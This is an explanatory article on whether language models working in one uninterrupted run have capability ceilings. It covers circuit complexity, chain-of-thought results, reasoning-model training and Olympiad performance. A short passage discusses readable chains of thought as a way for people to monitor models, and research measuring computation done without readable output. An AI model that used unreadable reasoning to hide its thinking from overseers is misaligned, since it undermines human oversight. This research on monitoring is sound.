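# Whether AI systems that rely on a single inference process have capability ceilings

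## The claim that one inference process is not enough

Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around large language models, which are neural networks that generate text. Since the early 2020s, researchers have disagreed about how much such a model can do by itself. Some argue that a model working alone, in one uninterrupted run of text, cannot carry out a complex project, and that it needs calculators, search engines, stored notes or other models around it. Others expect better models to make most of these additions unnecessary. Developers face a practical version of this question whenever a model fails at a task and they have to decide whether to wait for a better model or build something around the current one.

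### How a language model generates text

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. To generate a token, software runs the text so far through the network's fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model), and the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 forward passes. All the text the network uses, including the user's question and the unfinished answer, must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can attend to at once.

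Much of the dispute stems from two features of this loop. The network uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one, so extra computation has to come from extra tokens. The network's weights, the numbers learned in training, also stay fixed while it runs, so whatever the model draws on was either in its training data or is in the context window.

### What counts as one system

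People say "the model" or "the AI" of at least five different arrangements. In order of added machinery:

1. A single forward pass. The answer is simply the next token, "yes" or "no" for instance, with no working.
2. One long chain of thought. The model writes intermediate text before its answer, and every later token can depend on that text. Reasoning models, which developers train (usually by reinforcement learning) to do this at length, belong here as long as they have no tools.
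3. One model in a loop with tools. Some of the output is a tool call, text that outside software treats as a request: run this code, search for this phrase. The software does so and pastes the result into the context, and the model continues from there.
4. A scaffold that manages memory. The scaffold is the software around the model. Besides supplying tools it can save notes to files, swap old text for a summary, or restart the model with a clean context.
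5. Several agents. Separate instances of a model, each with its own context, take parts of the work and exchange messages.

Only the first two arrangements count as a single inference process, because in them one model produces one continuous run of tokens without outside help. Scores vary with the arrangement, so "Grok 4's score" could mean any of three results that Scientific American reported when xAI launched the model in 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent on its own and 38.6 percent with tools, and a version that used several agents scored 44.4 percent.

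Not everyone draws the line after the second arrangement. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as something that predicts the next token, and a compound system as anything with several interacting parts, even if the parts are repeated calls to the same model. By that definition, Google was already using a compound system when it sampled 32 answers per question from its Gemini model and took the most common one if enough of them agreed. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, draws the line further out in a June 2025 interview with Latent Space, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He accepts a model calling a tool that checks whether a chess move is legal, but objects to software that lets the model play an illegal move and then take it back.

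*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) defines the model most narrowly. The paper argues that a system which takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own", and a footnote treats a request for step-by-step working as a change to the original prompt. So when Brown says a model can do something and Kambhampati says it cannot, they may mean different things by "model".

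### The argument, and three kinds of ceiling

The argument for this claim is roughly as follows. A complex project has many parts that constrain one another, so changing one can break another. It requires some exact calculations and some facts that were never in the training data, and it lasts longer than one context window can hold. A model working alone has no exact calculator, no access to the outside world and no memory beyond its window, and it has trouble keeping many interacting parts consistent. Therefore, a model must use tools and external systems to finish such projects.

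Brown accepts the premise about missing facts, which is the hardest to deny. He told Latent Space that a model without web access either knows when somebody was born or doesn't, and that more thinking yields at best an educated guess. The premise proves slightly less than it seems to, because a user can paste the missing fact into the prompt and the single process can continue as before. But the process cannot discover halfway through that it needs a fact and then retrieve it.

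The premise about interacting parts is vaguer, and Kambhampati and colleagues state it most specifically. They distinguish knowing what usually goes into a plan from assembling steps that do not interfere with each other. A model can produce a plausible wedding plan because nobody executes it line by line. In their tests, models generated more workable plans when the researchers simplified the world so that actions no longer interfered, as one would expect if the interactions were the hard part. A related concern accompanies the premise about length, that small errors accumulate over a long task.

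The word "must" in the conclusion can express three different claims, each about a different kind of ceiling. A ceiling in principle is a task the system could not do no matter how much scale, training or running time it had. A ceiling under a budget is a task the system could do, but only with more tokens, time or money than anyone has. A ceiling of current models is a task that today's models fail but better models of the same kind might manage.

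To check whether an eight-digit number is prime, it is enough to try dividing it by the 1,229 primes below 10,000. A model could write out the long division in roughly a hundred thousand tokens, which fits in a large context window. If the model gets the wrong answer, it has made a mistake that a more careful model might avoid, so the failure is at most a ceiling of current models.

Testing whether a 300-digit number is prime, about the size cryptographers need, would take even a computer far too long by trial division. Standard tests instead raise a small number to an enormous power and check the remainder. By the school method, one round takes about a thousand squarings of 300-digit numbers. Each squaring takes some 90,000 single-digit multiplications, and finding the remainder takes about as many again, so the total is near 180 million small steps. A model that handled several digits at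 a time would need fewer, but still many times what a window of a million tokens holds. With a large enough window and enough time, a model could in principle finish the test, so the ceiling here comes from the budget. Spending money this way would be absurd when a computer finishes the test in a fraction of a second and a model that can call a code interpreter needs only a few lines of code.

The task has no ceiling in principle for a model that can write without a length limit, because the procedure is finite and every step is simple. A single forward pass, however, has to classify a number as prime or composite in a fixed number of layers, no matter how long the number is. There may be lengths at which every network of a given depth fails, but that is a question for complexity theory, and observing models fail cannot establish it.

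### The case for modular systems

In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) at the company AI21 Labs made an early case for modular language-model systems. They listed information that a trained model lacks by design, such as today's exchange rate or a firm's client list. They also pointed out that GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only 80 percent of three-digit sums right, 26 percent of four-digit sums and 9 percent of five-digit sums. They accepted that larger models would improve, but argued that they would never be as robust as a pocket calculator from the 1970s.

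The proposed remedy was a router that sends each request to an "expert" module, which may be a language model, a calculator or a database. In the arithmetic test, the language model only had to extract the numbers and the operation from the sentence and pass them to the calculator. After training on single-digit problems alone, the system added numbers of up to nine digits without a mistake. The remaining errors came from the extraction step, where a version trained on numerals scored only 16 percent when the numbers were spelled out as words. Later models add four-digit numbers with ease, so the complaint about arithmetic described a ceiling of the models of the time, but a model on its own still cannot look up this morning's exchange rate.

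Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, reached a similar design from a different starting point, before language models could do much. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence is a property of a collection of task-focused services, one of which develops new services, and no single agent needs to have it. He doubted that training one undifferentiated network on everything would work well. A driving system trained only on roads will seldom encounter a child running after a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so it does better to use a separate, broader model of how people behave. Likewise, a system for theoretical physics should use a strong mathematical system rather than rediscover the mathematics itself.

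These arguments concern cost and quality, and Drexler does not claim that the single system is impossible. Single language models have since learned to translate, converse and program, which counts against his expectation about training. It counts less against his expectation about use, because his later essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, published in AI Prospects, points to general models that direct specialised agents.

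Kambhampati and colleagues come closest to asserting a ceiling in principle. Suppose a model is asked whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms. No procedure can settle all such questions in a bounded time, yet the model produces its one-word answer as quickly as it would for any other question. In their tests, only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus solved 59 percent of 600 block-stacking problems, but none when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, which left the logic of the puzzle unchanged. These scores are out of date because both models predate reasoning models. The argument about constant time doesn't depend on which models were tested, but it applies only to a single token. It does not rule out solving such problems with a long chain of thought, where the number of forward passes can grow with the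 problem.

Their alternative, LLM-Modulo, is a loop in which the model proposes a plan, a bank of external critics tests it, and the critics' objections go back to the model for another attempt. If the critics are sound, any plan that passes their tests is also sound, but whether the loop finds one depends on how well the model guesses. The critics sit outside the model because GPT-4, in the group's graph-colouring experiments, was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own work made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring.

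Zaharia and colleagues base much of their case on return on investment. In their hypothetical example, the best model solves 30 percent of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35 percent. Sampling many programs from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80 percent. Google's AlphaCode 2 did work this way, generating up to a million candidate programs for a single problem. They also see no clear end to scaling, so the ceiling they describe is mostly a budget limit.

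Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, put the claim more strongly in 2025, writing in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* that language models joined to code interpreters, databases or logic solvers can do things that the models alone "simply can't, and will never be able to do". His example supports a weaker claim. A model that miscounts the letter r in a word can still write a one-line program that counts it correctly, but he concedes that a better model can count the letters itself, at about a million times the cost.

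The most recent statement of the modular side is *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026), which tested nine models on editing 3D scenes from written instructions. The models ranged from one with 494 million parameters to leading commercial models. One sub-task was to work out which objects an instruction refers to. When the models handled the whole editing task, the smallest scored 5 percent on this sub-task and the best scored 68 percent. Gowda then had ordinary software identify these objects before consulting the model, and eight of the nine models, including the smallest, scored exactly 91 percent. Larger models were still better at naming unlabelled shapes, which no fixed rule could do for them.

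The study is small (88 test cases, one domain, one author), and one of its results counts against the claim. On choosing the right editing operation, two of the strongest models scored 100 percent on their own. With the hand-built software controlling the process, every model scored 86 percent, which was a large improvement for weak models but a decline for strong ones.

### The case that scale absorbs hand-built structure

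That pattern fits the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the short essay that most defenders of scale go back to. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into the program, which helps at first and then stops helping. Eventually a more general method overtakes it by using far more computation, through search or learning. He attributes this to the falling price of computing, which researchers tend to treat as constant. A scaffold that encodes a programmer's idea of how to divide up a task seems likely to be overtaken in the same way.

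It is less clear that the essay is an argument against tools. Sutton objects in it to building in human knowledge of a domain, and one of his examples of success is the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, which did not leave everything to a neural network. Brooker relies on this distinction when he says that running a program encodes what computer science has learned, not "how we think we think". Sutton takes a harder line in remarks to *Nature* carried by *Scientific American*, saying that the lesson still applies and that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element to today's AI is "probably a mistake". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known advocate of such hybrids, draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he defends a 2025 Apple study in which language models solved the Tower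 of Hanoi puzzle with a few discs but failed with many. He thinks critics maligned the study unfairly and now considers it vindicated.

Brown gives the most concrete precedent for the scale side. He told Latent Space that before reasoning models existed, engineers built elaborate systems that made many calls to GPT-4o to get something like reasoning. Once reasoning models arrived, asking the model directly often gave a better result. He expects today's scaffolds, and the routers that choose between models, to be "washed away by scale" in the same way, and he advises developers against spending six months on something that may be obsolete in six months. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, credits the progress since 2019 primarily to more data and computing power, and presents reasoning models as a new dimension along which to scale. This is only one precedent,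 and it concerns scaffolds that imitated reasoning, not ones that supply a database or a calculator, but the change happened quickly. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests using innovations in compound systems as an early indicator of what leading models will later be able to do.

The scale side does not reject multi-agent systems, either. Brown works on them, and he objects only to structure that people design by hand. He compares present-day AIs to cavemen and thinks that billions of them, cooperating and competing over a long time, could build up something like a civilisation. He also concedes that the cost of ever longer thinking is "one potential ceiling", and that a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to test.

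## What one pass can compute and what written reasoning adds

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that runs every token of the text through the same stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation for one token use what the layer below produced for earlier tokens. Results therefore move up the stack and forward along the text, but never back down. A result computed in layer 40 can reach layer 10 only if the model writes it as a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

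In one pass, a network can do a huge amount of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. A longer prompt gives it more tokens to process in parallel but adds no layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates this limit for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, by counting simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, along the longest path from the text to the next token. The path has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest model analysed and at most 11,662 in the largest. Much of the path consists of adding up long lists of numbers, so the number of useful reasoning steps is presumably far smaller. In the largest model, doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the path.

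### The class TC0

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs as its input grows. Its standard model for a machine of fixed depth is a circuit, an arrangement of gates that each take yes-or-no inputs and output a yes or a no. An AND gate outputs yes if all its inputs are yes, an OR gate if any are, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length n (as n² or n³ does, but not 2ⁿ) and the depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, does not grow.

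A transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, sketches the usual proof. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit that does the same job, then joins the circuits together. Attention averages over all the tokens, which requires counting, and the circuits can do this with majority gates. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the joined circuit is fixed too. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, which is just enough to keep track of positions.

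TC0 includes substantial tasks, such as sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers, because most of the work in both can happen in parallel. Difficulties arise with tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Five cups and 100 swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and somebody swaps two at a time, 100 times. Swapping the second and fifth cups gives AECDB, and then swapping the first and second gives EACDB. A model reads the list of swaps and has to give the final order. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a formal version of this game, called S5, in which each move may rearrange all five cups at once.

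With two cups, the task would be easy for a fixed-depth circuit because only the number of swaps matters, and an even number leaves the cups as they were. With three or four cups, the order of the swaps also matters, but a few rounds of similar counting are enough. This method fails at five cups. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is complete for NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve when every gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. "Complete" means that any problem in NC1 can be translated into a sequence of rearrangements of five cups, with the answer read off the final row. These problems include simulating simple machines and evaluating logical formulas, which is why *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses the task as a general model for keeping track of changing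 situations.

So if a fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC0 circuits could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P, the seemingly much larger class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

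The theorem is about handling "any number" of swaps, and 100 may not be too many for one pass. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, giving 50 rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on. Seven rounds would reduce 100 swaps to a single rearrangement, and 20 rounds would be enough for a million. A network with several dozen layers may well have room for that. The theorem therefore does not explain why a particular model fails at 100 swaps or predict that the next one will.

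Another limit depends on no unproved conjecture, but it is even further from practice. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with L layers fails at a task that chains L look-ups, each depending on the last, once the prompt is long enough relative to the network's width. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that for Qwen-2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, the prompt would need so many tokens that writing out the number would take more than 10³⁴ digits.

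### Writing the steps down

If the model instead writes out the row after every swap, it needs only the previous line and the next swap to produce each new line. Five cups can stand in 120 different orders and there are 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every possible step. One pass can easily handle each step. The model now carries out the 100 dependent steps one after another in the text, which has room for them, instead of through its layers in a single pass.

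Current models do something close to this. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested several of them on a version of the cup game in which five people swap rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5, reasoning without tools, tracked the swaps correctly in all five 1,000-swap test documents. It used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 30 per swap at every length.

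How much written reasoning helps depends on how many steps the model may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) establishes most of this relationship, and later results in the survey cover the rest.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Five cups, any number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | No, unless TC0 = NC1 |
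| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | No, unless TC0 = NC1 |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, and more | Yes |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Yes |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can compute | Yes |

A logarithmic number of steps is only about 20 for an input of a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that this many steps could add at most a little power, and they could not name a problem where it would help. Later proofs lowered the limit to TC0 itself. With a linear number of steps, the model can write one line per swap. That is enough for the cup game, which needs only 120 states, one for each order of the cups.

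The two bottom rows come from simulating a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It is slow but can run any program that an ordinary computer can. A transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol the head wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the network adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then copies the symbol written the last time the head was there. All of this fits into one pass, so a program that runs for a million steps takes about a million tokens.

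### What the proofs assume

These constructions use idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention divides its weight equally among only the best-matching tokens, whereas real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. They also slightly change how the network rescales its numbers between layers. The attention assumption now looks less important, because Jiang and colleagues, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, proved in 2026 that softmax transformers with log precision can also simulate any Turing machine.

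Precision is a bigger worry, because real networks use a fixed number of bits, often 16, however long the text gets. Under that assumption, a model that answers immediately drops from TC0 to AC0, the same class without majority gates, and for some long inputs it cannot tell whether most of the bits are ones. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) found an even tighter limit for fixed-precision transformers that lack positional encodings, the signals that tell a network where in the text each token stands. Such a model can't carry out a long calculation, because if it never stops writing, its output eventually turns into a loop in which no token occurs more than once.

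Real models do have positional encodings, though, and written reasoning can add power even at fixed precision. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) cites a theorem by Li and colleagues showing that a fixed-precision transformer can compute whatever a circuit of T gates computes by writing roughly T tokens. The theorem requires the network to get slightly wider as inputs get longer, and it allows a different network for each input length.

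Strictly speaking, no deployed model is a Turing machine, because its precision and context window are both finite. A laptop isn't one either, because its memory is finite, but people still treat laptops as general-purpose computers. The context window is a much tighter limit than a laptop's memory, but it is also a limit on memory, and developers can enlarge it.

### What written reasoning cannot supply

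In principle, written reasoning removes the ceiling on computation, because a model with enough steps and memory could write out any calculation a code interpreter can do. Some problems remain out of reach, including the theorem-proving example from Kambhampati and colleagues, but no computer program can solve those in general, so adding a program to the model would not help.

However, Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes will often be impractical. The 300-digit primality test is an example, even though primality testing is in P.

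More reasoning steps can't supply missing facts. Suppose the 57th swap is missing from the list of 100. Any of ten swaps could have happened at that point, and each leads to a different final row. A model that reasons for long enough can work out all ten rows and identify the information needed to choose between them. But it can't determine which row is correct, because nothing in its weights or context depends on what happened at swap 57.

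### Latent and looped reasoning

A network can also reuse its layers without writing anything. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its final internal numbers back in as input for the next step instead of producing a token. A looped transformer sends the whole text through the same layers several times before it answers.

Xu and Sato compare these designs with chain of thought by treating a task as a diagram of small calculations, with arrows from each one to those that need its result. Chain of thought does these calculations one at a time, so the number of written steps grows with the number of calculations. In each loop, a looped transformer can do every calculation whose inputs are ready, so the number of loops grows only with the length of the longest chain of arrows. For the cup game, this could mean about seven rounds of pairwise combining instead of 100 written lines. But the network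 has to be wide enough to hold all the results it computes at once, and in their construction its size grows with the size of the diagram.

Chain of thought has its own advantage because a model usually draws each token at random from a list of likely ones, which lets it run algorithms that depend on random sampling. Xu and Sato show that it can therefore estimate the number of solutions to certain puzzles when a deterministic latent process can't do so efficiently. Looping and writing both get around the fixed number of layers, and they differ mostly in efficiency.

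It is less clear whether training can make latent designs work over long sequences. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) tested models on tracking five items through up to 64 rearrangements. A model trained step by step, with its internal state fed back, solved every length in its training range, while an ordinary transformer of the same depth did not. When the model instead learned from a teacher of limited depth, it failed on sequences longer than those it had trained on.

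There is also a safety argument for keeping the steps in writing, because people can read a chain of thought and check it for signs of trouble. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason. At present, most long serial computation has to pass through text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures how much serial computation open-weight models can do without producing anything readable. That amount mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

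### What models do without written reasoning

All these theorems concern which networks could exist, but training often fails to find one. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes training transformers to track five items with written steps, which is possible in theory. The transformers learned this less reliably than two simpler tasks, and the results depended on the random starting point. On sequences of length 50, they had trouble copying the right label from earlier in the text. The results were still improving with more training, so they may not tell us much about larger models.

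Without written steps, models can fail on sequences of just two events. Lee gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, sequences in which each event rearranged all five items. It got the final state right in 3 of 100 two-event sequences without visible reasoning, and in 96 of 100 when it wrote intermediate steps. Random guessing would be right about once in 120 tries. A model with 0.8 billion parameters answered 296 of 299 one-event sequences correctly but only 2 of 299 with two events.

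TC0 can't explain this, because combining two rearrangements takes a table of only 120 by 120 entries, which a network of this size can easily store. The 27B model usually repeated the latest event as if it were the new state, so its errors may partly come from misinterpreting the question. The samples are also small, and the only author works for a company that is developing an alternative method. Still, a model that needs written steps for two events is doing far less than its layers could in principle do, so this is a fairly low ceiling of current models.

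Written reasoning also improves accuracy on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Kurtulush tested three models from 2024, giving them 2,048 tokens for written reasoning and, on most benchmarks, 32 for direct answers, which left little room for working. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, written reasoning raised Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy from 39.9 to 93.8 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13.8 to 73.6 percent. Gains on competition mathematics were about as large. Within benchmarks, direct answers became less accurate as questions required more dependent steps, while accuracy with written reasoning hardly changed.

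On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, written reasoning added less than five points for any of the three models. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, based on a review of more than 100 papers and its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. Remembering a fact takes few dependent steps, so the extra text helps little.

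Kurtulush also sorts the benchmarks into complexity classes, and this part is much less convincing. Kurtulush labels GSM8K "P-complete", but GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and complexity classes describe what happens as problems grow without limit. A second model labelled the questions independently, and its labels agreed only weakly with the scheme. On HumanEval, a programming test, written reasoning raised the 32B model's score by 23 points but lowered a 7B model's by 29, so a model also has to be good enough to benefit from written reasoning.

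Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on arithmetic with up to 15 significant digits. With little or no reasoning, the models could add, average and sort almost perfectly. But no model without extended reasoning scored above 60 percent on multiplication, division or powers, where the score is roughly the share of leading digits a model gets right before its first mistake. Long reasoning improved the results but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the commercial ones complied, so the true scores may be lower.

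Multiplication lies inside TC0, so a fixed number of layers doesn't rule it out. Part of models' difficulty with it seems to come from tokenization, which usually splits a number into several tokens. When Kreitner and colleagues encoded each number as a single token built from its binary digits, even small models learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly without writing out steps.

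## How far long reasoning without tools has gone

Being able to write out steps helps a model only if the steps are useful, and the first large language models rarely kept writing useful steps for long. They had learned by predicting the next token of existing text, most of which leaves out the false starts that came before it. Since 2024, developers have also trained models on the models' own attempts at problems, and the resulting reasoning models can write chains of thought tens of thousands of tokens long.

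### Training on checkable answers

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version. Given a maths problem with a known answer, the model writes, say, 16 solutions, each with its own chain of thought. A simple program, the verifier, compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the verifier runs tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts slightly more probable and the incorrect ones slightly less so, and the updated model repeats the process on more problems. Formally, the objective is to maximise J(θ) = E[r], the average reward r over all problems and attempts, where θ stands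 for the network's weights.

GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

The verifier checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer earns the full reward. The model isn't told how long to reason, and its chains get longer when longer ones succeed more often. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. One with 32 billion parameters went from an average of 1,426 tokens per answer to 4,989, and its accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 43.0 to 61.3 percent. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which already wrote long chains, went from 10,422 tokens to 6,479 while its accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent.

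A program can compare two numbers or run a test, but it can't easily tell whether a proof written in English is valid. That made proof writing harder to train this way, and a better test of what a model can do alone.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each and two sessions of four and a half hours. Contestants have to write proofs, so one false step can ruin pages of work, and a model without tools has no outside check to catch it.

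For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof to search for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step for errors, and AlphaGeometry 2 to handle geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score, according to Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad*. A human first had to translate the problems into machine-readable form, as heise online's *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics* explains, and the computation took two to three days.

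A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in natural language within the students' time limit, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI had not officially entered, and three former medallists graded its work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's system had no internet access or tools. Google's system worked entirely in natural language, so it did not use Lean, but it may have had other tools, such as a calculator.

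Neither result clearly came from a single run. Google's model used "parallel thinking" to explore several solution paths at once, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that OpenAI's model used "extended computing at test time", a phrase that could mean one very long run or many runs at once.

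OpenAI's training method is also relevant to the predicted ceiling. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team of three, which included Noam Brown, used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof checkers. Such training therefore no longer seems to require an answer that a program can look up. The model also stated that it couldn't solve the sixth IMO problem. That is only one problem, but a model that can detect when its own proof has failed has less need for an outside checker.

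In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that the companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam. They had to submit solutions within a set time, and Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded them. The article doesn't give the time limit or mention tools or parallel attempts for either system.

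DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that the studio behind Xiaohongshu's model says it built a scaffold around a version of the model. The scaffold generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of what a single inference process can do.

Two informal tests also covered other models on the 2026 problems. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four leading models and reported full marks for all of them, but The Standard does not describe how he ran or graded the test. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight released models, which received each problem with one instruction and a tool for submitting the final solution. Cline sells the scaffold in which the models ran, and two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the solutions.

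The need for a formal proof system was thus a limit of the 2024 models. The results are weaker evidence that a single unbroken run is enough.

### Many short attempts or one long one

A system that samples many attempts in parallel is running several inference processes, even if they all come from one model. Each attempt is generated without access to the others' text, so something outside them has to select the final answer. For numerical answers, software can take a majority vote. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, so a person or a program has to evaluate them, often through another call to the model.

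Still, parallel sampling adds much less than a search engine or a calculator does, because it brings in no new facts and the model produces every step of the reasoning. Google's 2025 score is therefore good evidence that a model can write Olympiad proofs without a formal checker, though it doesn't show what one run can do.

In principle, one long run could replace many parallel ones by writing out the attempts in sequence and then comparing them, but there are practical obstacles. If each attempt took 50,000 tokens, 64 of them would fill 3.2 million tokens, which is more than a million-token context window holds, and the user would wait about 64 times as long as with parallel runs. The computation for attention also grows with the square of the text's length, so a token late in a long run takes more computation than one in a short run.

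*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing one long run with many short ones can fail altogether. Its task uses a graph (a set of points joined by lines) made up of two separate pieces. The model gets only a shuffled list of the lines, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to decide which destination is connected to the start.

In the simplest version, each piece is a single path with the start at one end. Suppose each path is 100 lines long and the model can look up the neighbours of one point with each written step. Following the path takes 99 steps. With 49 or fewer, no strategy does better than a coin toss, because the part of the path the model has looked up contains no clue about where the path ends. A majority vote among a million such runs is also no better than a coin toss.

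The rule of one look-up per step is a simplification, and the researchers say they can't derive it from how transformers work. They also prove a result without it, assuming instead that TC0 circuits can't solve every problem that needs only logarithmic memory, which is unproved but widely believed. The earlier results showed that a transformer that writes a fixed number of steps stays within TC0. Majority gates can count votes, so adding a vote also stays within TC0. So for large graphs, a polynomial number of very short runs plus a vote is hardly better than guessing, while one run of polynomial length solves every case.

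The "exponentially many" runs in the paper's subtitle come from graphs with junctions where a short branch, a long branch and a dead end look alike at first. A run with room only for the shortest route has to guess correctly at every junction. Small transformers trained to write shortest routes succeeded about as often as guessing would. On the largest graphs, the odds of guessing the route were 1 in 768, so an even chance of at least one success would take over 500 attempts. A transformer of the same size that had learned to write out a systematic search, including wrong turns, found a route every time.

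Three open models with 32 billion parameters showed the same trend. They needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did better than chance, and below that length voting hardly helped. Once runs were long enough, further length brought smaller gains, and adding runs became more efficient than lengthening them.

The researchers chose graphs that favour long runs, but many problems are different. Separate runs can search for a divisor of a large number by each trying different candidates, and a single division confirms a success. For Olympiad problems, the length and number of runs probably both matter. An idea may turn up in only one attempt out of many, but an attempt too short to finish the proof is of little use.

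In another experiment with the junction graphs, Mirtaheri and colleagues took a transformer that had learned to write direct routes and repeatedly retrained it on its own successful attempts, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Some of these attempts contained backtracking, although none of its original training examples had. After four rounds, its success rate on mid-sized graphs had risen from 21 to 92 percent, and its successful chains had become longer.

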